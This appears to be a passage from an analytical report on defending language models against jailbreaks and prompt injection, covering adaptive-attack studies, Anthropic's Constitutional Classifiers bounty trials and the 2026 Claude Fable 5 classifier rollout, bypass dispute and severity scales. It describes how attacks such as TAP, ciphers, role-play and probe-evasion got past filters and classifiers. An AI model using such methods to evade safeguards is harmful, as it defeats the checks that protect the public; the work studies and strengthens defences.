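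Google used three automated attack programs. Actor Critic and TAP write instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens. Each program optimised its attack against Gemini without a defence in the fixed test, and against the defended system in the adapted test. The table shows the success rate of each program's best attack on new conversations, in per cent. *Self-reflection* prompts Gemini to assess whether an attack has succeeded. The *user-instruction check* uses a separate model, which doesn't see the retrieved text, to assess whether Gemini's response is plausible given the user's request.

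| Defence | Actor Critic, fixed → adapted | Beam Search, fixed → adapted | TAP, fixed → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 |
| User-instruction check | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

Without a defence, each of the three attacks succeeded at least 96.8% of the time. Paraphrasing worked best against random tokens and worst against natural language, as in the jailbreak experiments. An attacker who could choose among the three would use TAP, which succeeded 95.2% of the time against paraphrasing.

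The user-instruction check is an exception, since adapting the attacks barely helped any of them against it. The checker is hard to mislead because it never reads the attacker's text. Google warns, however, that this kind of defence may be overfitted to a simple test in which the attacker wants a single unauthorised action.

#### When adaptation makes an attack worse

Two of the three attacks became less successful against paraphrasing after adaptation. Across eight defences and three attack programs, the adapted attack did at least as well as the fixed one in only 16 of 24 cases. Google suspects that some defences give the search program noisy feedback, so it can't identify which changes are improvements, even though successful prompts exist. Attacks optimised on the undefended model then do better because the search had clearer feedback.

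A low success rate for an adapted attack may reflect a poor search for prompts that work. Chang and colleagues tested their system, GuardrailAgent, by rewriting 1,440 jailbreaks until they no longer resembled the ones in its collection. Of the rewritten prompts, 1.4% succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. They suggest that the rewriting removed some of what had made the jailbreaks work. But their procedure stopped as soon as a prompt looked unfamiliar, whether or not it still worked as a jailbreak. An attacker would have kept the original whenever it worked better, so the 1.4% figure is not evidence that the system's failure rate is below 4.9%.

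#### Harmless text and serving cost

Google measured the effect of paraphrasing on harmless text by having an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarise 1,000 spam emails that contained no hidden instructions, using ten different prompts. An automatic rater gave the summaries an average score of 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. The difference is small compared with the spread of the scores, so paraphrasing evidently did no harm. Summarising is a lenient test, though, because summaries leave out detail. Google expects paraphrasing to do more harm to complicated or detailed text, which its data may not have included.

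Paraphrasing adds one model call, which must finish before the main model can start answering. A smaller paraphraser would take less computation but might lose more detail.

The protection also varied between versions of Gemini. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing cut the success rate of Actor Critic from 97.6% to 1% when the attack was not adapted to the defence, and Google rated the defence "effective". On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the unadapted attack still succeeded 53% of the time against paraphrasing. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but an operator who changed models and relied on the first result would have greatly overestimated the protection.

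#### What carries over to jailbreaks

The exact rates don't transfer to jailbreaks. An injection attack must produce one precise action with the right data, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers, which should make jailbreaks easier. But paraphrasing can help against a jailbreak by exposing a harmful request that the target model will refuse. An instruction to send an email isn't harmful in itself, so the paraphraser and the target model should both be less likely to refuse it.

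The result on harmless text also applies only to prompt injection. Google paraphrased the retrieved text but not the user's request. A jailbreak defence has to paraphrase the request itself, which can lose the user's exact requirements.

Plain-language instructions can survive rewording, and an attacker who can query the defended system can find ones that do, as PAIR did on Vicuna.

The user-instruction check has no direct equivalent for jailbreaks, because it compares the response with a request from someone trustworthy, and in a jailbreak the request comes from the attacker.

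### Small filters under adapted attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, adapted attacks raised the success rate from the reported 2% to 96%.

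Four of the 12 were safety classifiers, which the paper calls filter models. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as email and travel bookings, and some of the text it retrieves contains hostile instructions. The fixed attack was a template supplied with the benchmark, so its success rate isn't the figure each filter's developer claimed. For the adapted attack, a language model proposed new instructions, was given the system's response, and tried again up to 800 times. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, in percentages except for the median number of queries.

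| Filter | Fixed attack success | Adapted attack success | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |
| Prompt Guard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |

PIGuard is the clearest case of a misleading fixed test, because it stopped every fixed attack but only 29% of the adapted ones. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attacks.

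The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so a test using only that attack would have given every filter a perfect score. Adapted attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no filter or with Prompt Guard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

PIGuard gave partial protection, but with it in place Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as before. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would still protect Gemini if an operator raised the threshold enough to bring false positives down to an acceptable rate. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter can't block them without also blocking real notes.

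Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to safety classifiers in general. The attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service needn't reveal, and three of the filters are small models built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design isn't public. Adapted attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against the two jailbreak defences in the study, a protective prompt and a training method called Circuit Breakers, but neither defence is a paraphraser, a multi-step check or a separate classifier.

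### Larger classifiers and combined defences

Some evidence suggests that a larger classifier can better resist adapted attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked each with a program that used information about how it worked. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% with an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier that checked both the prompt and the answer. A vote over altered copies lowered the rate only to 65%. The other five safeguards, including a perplexity filter and two linear probes, made no measurable difference.

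A second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The earlier 3% success rate was therefore partly a result of the choice of attack, and a third attack might do better still.

One probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attacker had searched for prompts that the probe scored as harmless. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier attacks that obtain a harmful answer while keeping the model's activations close to those for harmless text. Both kinds of attack require information from inside the system, so they don't show how easily an ordinary user could fool a probe on a closed model.

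Combining seven safeguards gave less protection than Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from tests of each one alone. Wherever their data allowed a comparison, attacks beat all seven more often than estimated. The combination also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimated 60%. The researchers had set the adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a different collection of harmless instructions, but this low false positive rate did not carry over to the test prompts.

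*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. It recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request alone.

### Whether a breakable defence still deters people

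Few users will probably adapt an attack to a defence, because doing so takes technical skill, many queries and sometimes access that only a researcher has. A defence that fails against adapted attacks might therefore still stop nearly everyone who copies a jailbreak from a website.

*The Attacker Moves Second* concedes part of this, calling filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. It says it aims to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard that is, so it assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power. That assumption is normal in computer security, but an operator who only wants to reduce misuse needs to know how hard the defence is to break.

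The effort required varies widely. UK AISI says that its method took months of research, and that on ordinary OpenAI accounts the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro behind a filter took only 21 to 46 queries. Google spent less than $10 to produce a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. TAP's best adapted attack against paraphrasing took about 1,080 queries. This much effort or expense would deter a curious user but would be unlikely to deter a criminal.

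Deterrence weakens further when attackers share their methods. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model, 95 with published jailbreaks and 5 with adapted attacks, and the defence stops 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. About 14 people succeed, rather than all 100. But if one of the five posts a universal jailbreak online, the other 95 can use it without any skill, and nearly 90 people could succeed until the operator notices. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how quickly the operator finds and blocks new attacks.

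The reply also assumes that the defence stops the attacks already in circulation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the user's input, deliberately used public prompts and an attacker who didn't know which defence was in place. It argues that failure in such a test can't be attributed to unusually determined attackers. This objection applies to paraphrasing and to voting over altered copies, since fixed role-play prompts and fluent rewrites often got past them without adaptation.

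A safety classifier deters attackers more if the provider closes accounts after repeated flags, because an automated search usually triggers many flags before it succeeds. This doesn't help if the attacker can download the classifier, as with Llama Guard or Prompt Guard, search in private, and send only the finished prompt to the real service. The prompt would still have to work on the target model, and the attacker may not have been able to test that beforehand.

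A successful adapted attack shows that someone with the tester's knowledge, access and money can break the defence. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence holds, because a better search might have succeeded. Either result is more useful if the tester reports how the success rate rises with the number of queries. An operator worried about rude jokes could accept a defence that breaks after 50 queries, but one worried about biological weapons would need to know what happens after many thousands.

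## Human red-teaming and traffic trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tested its safety classifiers against human attackers as well as automated attacks. It offered rewards to anyone who could break them, logged thousands of hours of attempts, and measured how often the classifiers refused real users. These trials measure the robustness and drawbacks of the same systems, though almost entirely for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

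### People against automated attacks in 2024

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), supports using human attackers. Experienced testers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B. All four change the model itself, and the study included no filters or separate safety classifiers.

The testers used an ordinary chat window and could send as many messages as they liked. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. The six automated attacks, which included GCG and PAIR, had to succeed with one message. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

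| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0 | 0 | 70.4 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't strictly comparable with the human result. On the other three defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six programs combined. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one message.

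The study doesn't isolate the effect of the extra messages, because the testers were also skilled and could change the model's randomness setting. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. But the judging favoured the defences, since a human jailbreak had to satisfy more reviewers than an automated one. A single-digit success rate for single-message attacks clearly did not mean a similarly low rate when people attacked through conversation.

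### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic calls its classifiers *Constitutional Classifiers* because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Sharma and colleagues describe the process:

1. Write down which kinds of content to block and which to allow.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests and answers for every category.
3. Multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by adding known jailbreak disguises, alone or in combination.
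4. Fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs, using these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes the composition of common cleaning products and the safe storage of household chemicals, so it covers the example question about which chemicals should never be stored together. Adding the allowed categories improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then tell allowed chemistry from forbidden chemistry without a very high threshold.

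The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree a code with the target model, whatever the coded message contains. This blocks one way of hiding the answer from the output classifier, but also affects people who want to play with ciphers.

The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. It can't take back a decision to stop, so the highest estimate so far determines what the user sees. If $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens, training therefore uses

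$$(1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} p_\tau,$$

where $\omega$ rises gradually from 0 to 1. At first, the classifier learns from its estimate at every token, which keeps training stable. Later, training penalises a single false peak in a harmless answer, because one peak would be enough to cut off a real user.

### The prototype

The prototype's two classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. The organisers explained the system's design, set ten CBRN questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

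Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs and participants' self-reported hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is therefore cautious, although participants may have overstated their hours.

Anthropic usually counted a question as answered if the response had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

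Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or obtained answers that gained points by being very long. The half-detail scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help people received. But half the detail was enough to earn the reward, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

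The prototype was robust but impractical for an ordinary product, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and needed a lot of computation. The trial shows that classifiers can resist determined attackers when usability hardly matters.

#### How partial answers could still limit harm

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, and a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer but only a 50% chance with half the detail. The best participant's results suggest full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, so the average chance per step is

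$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, with an unprotected model and $0.77^{50}$, or about 0.0002%, with the classifiers. The classifiers therefore reduce the chance by a factor of roughly 36,000. Sharma and colleagues, who simulated the process, give a factor of about 100,000.

The enormous factor depends on assuming that one failed step ends the attempt. Someone who notices a failure and asks again would lose time but might still succeed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model only as an illustration.

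### The version meant for ordinary use

For the later version, Anthropic built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited the constitution to chemical weapons. It also wrote more rules about allowed content and reset the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with generated attacks instead of human attackers, so the hours people spent red-teaming the prototype are not evidence that this version is robust.

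Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the held-out attempts by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. The attempts combined published jailbreak techniques, new ones from Anthropic's own testers, and ciphers and translations that the training examples had not used. To count as a success, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer, a lower threshold than in the prototype trial.

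The "held-out" attacks may not have been entirely new to the classifiers. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives under set limits, so the held-out attempts influenced the tuning if that dataset included them. The output classifier also checks Claude's answer instead of the disguised prompt, so a new input disguise doesn't necessarily give it unfamiliar text. It did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones, perhaps because the new disguises made Claude's answers stranger.

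An output classifier can also stop an answer too late. In a test of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information when the classifier cut them off.

#### Refusals and compute

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was not statistically significant.

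The classifiers block people who ask about chemistry much more often. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for specialists. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that Haiku interpreted advanced chemistry poorly.

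The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the compute cost of running the unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues based this figure on Anthropic's per-token prices and the average length of real requests, about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Because inputs were about 32 times as long as outputs, the classifiers spent nearly all their computation processing input. The overhead would be different for a product with short prompts and long answers.

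Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with and without written reasoning or worked examples. All three set-ups stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more than the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try for a week to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants had to get the model to answer each one before moving to the next.

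Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline universal, because the participant had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The most successful attacks used ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and harmless substitutes for sensitive words.

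The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on successful attacks.

Participants found one universal jailbreak in this trial and none against the prototype, in a broadly similar number of hours. Part of the difference may be because this trial's classifiers refused fewer harmless requests. But the two trials also used different questions and gave attackers different feedback, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from refusing less.

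### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported how attackers had exploited the separation between the two classifiers, and replaced them with an exchange classifier that reads the answer in the context of the conversation. This change raised computation by 50%. To reduce it, they eventually built a cascade in which a linear probe checks exchanges first and escalates some to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and refuses if the result is too high.

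Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a refusal. They then weight the error at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

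where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and a positive score means "probably harmful". A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless without much penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, in which it scored live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

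#### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system with three earlier designs. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that meets the half-detail standard on more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| Design | Compute, last generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
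| Single exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The compute column is relative to the last generation's classifiers, not the target model. The production system uses 3.5% as much computation as those classifiers. If they added 23.7% to the target model's computation, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), gives a similar figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

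The refusal column shows the percentage of all production requests that were refused. Its first row is 0.073% rather than 0.38% because Cunningham and colleagues measured their own newer version of the two-classifier design. Anthropic describes the final 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to 0.38%, but the drop from 0.073% is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused fewer requests than the production system.

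#### How firm the robustness figures are

The vulnerability rates come from few discoveries. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system, 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 to the cascade, and 1 in 198,000 to the production system. The one in the production system took 30 hours to discover, and attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total.

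The production system's rate, the lowest in the table, could be partly luck. If the system were no more robust than the last generation, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the last generation's rate, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps.

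For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The samples and the larger reward should have made the attackers more effective, so they don't explain the lower rates, but the new questions may have been harder.

Four jailbreaks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. One did the same with the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and no participant succeeded against the production system.

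### Whether robustness has to be expensive

The trials are good evidence that a classifier can be more robust without using more computation. The production system used about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and attackers found no more vulnerabilities per query in it than in that classifier.

Only part of this reduction comes from the cascade. Replacing one exchange classifier with a cascade of two cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but the newer second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself. The probe's contribution is clearer. In the cascade, the first classifier used a third as much computation as the second and escalated a tenth of traffic, for a total of $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the second classifier's computation. With a probe that uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the same formula gives 0.055, about an eighth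 as much, which matches the measured reduction.

Using more computation makes a classifier more robust if nothing else changes. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. More training examples and more varied disguises also helped, and neither adds computation to each request. Better design and training can therefore make a small classifier as robust as an older, larger one, but an operator with the new design could still gain robustness by using a bigger model.

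The overhead doesn't include what Anthropic spent on generating the training data, paying attackers and continually updating the classifiers. A small company has less traffic to spread that expense over. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone, it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A refusal rate averaged over all users would hide most of that difference.

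### The tester, the subject and the goal

Anthropic designed the defences, wrote the questions, set the rewards and ran the grading. Outside experts have found more than Anthropic's reward programme did. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. UK AISI reported dozens of vulnerabilities from biosecurity tests with Anthropic and OpenAI, and believes its later automated attack was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

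Flaws outside the classifier can matter too. One participant in the prototype trial seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system had a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed the bug.

The low refusal rates depend on the classifier's narrow subject. The chemical-weapons constitution lists phishing scams and homemade guns among the content the classifier should not flag, because other safeguards are supposed to deal with them. If an operator ran ten such classifiers, each for a different subject, and each refused a different 0.05% of harmless traffic, the total would be 0.5%. Overlap between subjects might reduce the total, but subjects such as fraud or harassment are harder to define than chemical weapons, which could raise it.

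Participants in the prototype trial tried gradual conversations, which had worked very well in 2024. But the published success rates combine all attack styles, so they don't show how much better the classifiers handle long conversations than the defences that Li, Han and colleagues tested.

A system can also prevent universal jailbreaks while still giving some harmful answers. In the prototype trial, more than 30 reports contained at least half the detail on the easiest question, compared with four on the hardest. In the public challenge, 339 of the 13,960 people who tried (about 2.4%) passed the first question. Such a system would be a serious obstacle for a novice who needs reliable help with 50 steps, but might not be for someone who needs only one answer.

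## Records from deployed products

In June 2026, Anthropic began guarding a public model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers much wider in scope than those in its weapons trials. The public record from the next three months gives an unusually full account of how such a defence works in use.

### Launch with a fallback

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. To release the model quickly, Anthropic chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests, including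 harmless ones.

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, as expected given the fallback.

Before the launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, so the perfect score against published techniques already looked like an upper limit on the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

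According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic had also planned a safeguard that would lower the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing rival models, without telling them. After strong criticism from researchers, the company switched within days to a visible fallback. The hidden version would have made outside measurement nearly impossible, because testers couldn't have known whether a weak answer had been deliberately degraded.

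### Rates per session, per task and per subject

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from several outside testers, who reported rates higher than 5%. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index of model ability, found that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

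An anonymous tester also ran a small experiment, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, with 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Measured by | What the rate counts | Diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
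| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| Anonymous test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent because they have different denominators. If every session contains 20 requests and 5% of sessions include a fallback, the share of requests that fall back could range from 0.25%, if each affected session has only one, to 5%, if the classifiers flag every request in those sessions. We therefore can't tell from the session rate alone whether many users have a minor annoyance or a few have a product that hardly works.

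The exam results suggest that the flags were concentrated. The test had 15 questions in each subject:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

All 43 blocked questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, came from the first four subjects, where the classifiers blocked 72% of questions. If 2% of a service's traffic concerned those subjects, the same classifiers would block about 1.4% of all requests, but a biology student would find the model nearly useless.

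The test is too small to support finer comparisons. Its write-up emphasises that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, a difference of four questions. None of the 15 computer-security questions was blocked, but the true rate could still be almost 20%. The result also applies only to exam questions, and the results for Vals AI's cybersecurity questions were very different.

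Long tasks probably also raise the rate because an agent that works through dozens of steps gives the classifiers dozens of chances to flag something. On Agents' Last Exam, the classifiers could switch a task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 midway. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the switch lowered the pass rate.

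The effect of a flag also depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 normally took over, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. When Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.2% with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.2 points.

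All these measurements describe the products only at the time of testing. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", but the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

### A reported bypass and a suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

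According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed controls on the model after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the fix affected users.

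The 99% figure applies to one known technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retraining worked less well against close variants. An attacker who had read about the new classifier would try such a variant first.

### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic calls the bypass minor. It sets its classifiers to block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the threshold still obtains nothing dangerous. In the company's view, the Amazon researchers reached only this margin and obtained routine defensive work, the kind security staff do when they look for flaws in their own software.

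Anthropic supported this view by giving the same problems to other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

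The comparison is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but describes no test on harder targets. It also had a commercial interest in concluding that the risk was small.

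The exploit code is harder to describe as routine defence. In a July post on what the classifiers should stop, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends to block for ordinary users. By that standard the safeguard failed, even though the result was of little use to an attacker. Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether the safeguard failed with whether the result was dangerous. A government concerned with the first question has reason to worry about even a harmless bypass, because a later one may cause harm.

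Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". There was no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a product. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors complain that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

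### Rating a narrow bypass and a broad one

Anthropic published a draft severity scale in July, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* notes that the partners also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a similar draft for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

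- *Capability gain* measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools and models. A 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as useful for attacks as one without safeguards.
- *Capability scope* measures how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for.
- *Ease of deployment* measures how little skill and human effort an attack needs once someone has the technique.
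- *Ease of discovery* measures how easily an attacker can find the technique.

The scope score measures how broadly a jailbreak works. A jailbreak that works for only one action or target, and that nobody can adapt to others, gets a 0. One that works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, gets a 3, the top score. This is a much lower bar than the usual definition of a universal jailbreak, so a 3 doesn't mean that the safeguards have failed completely.

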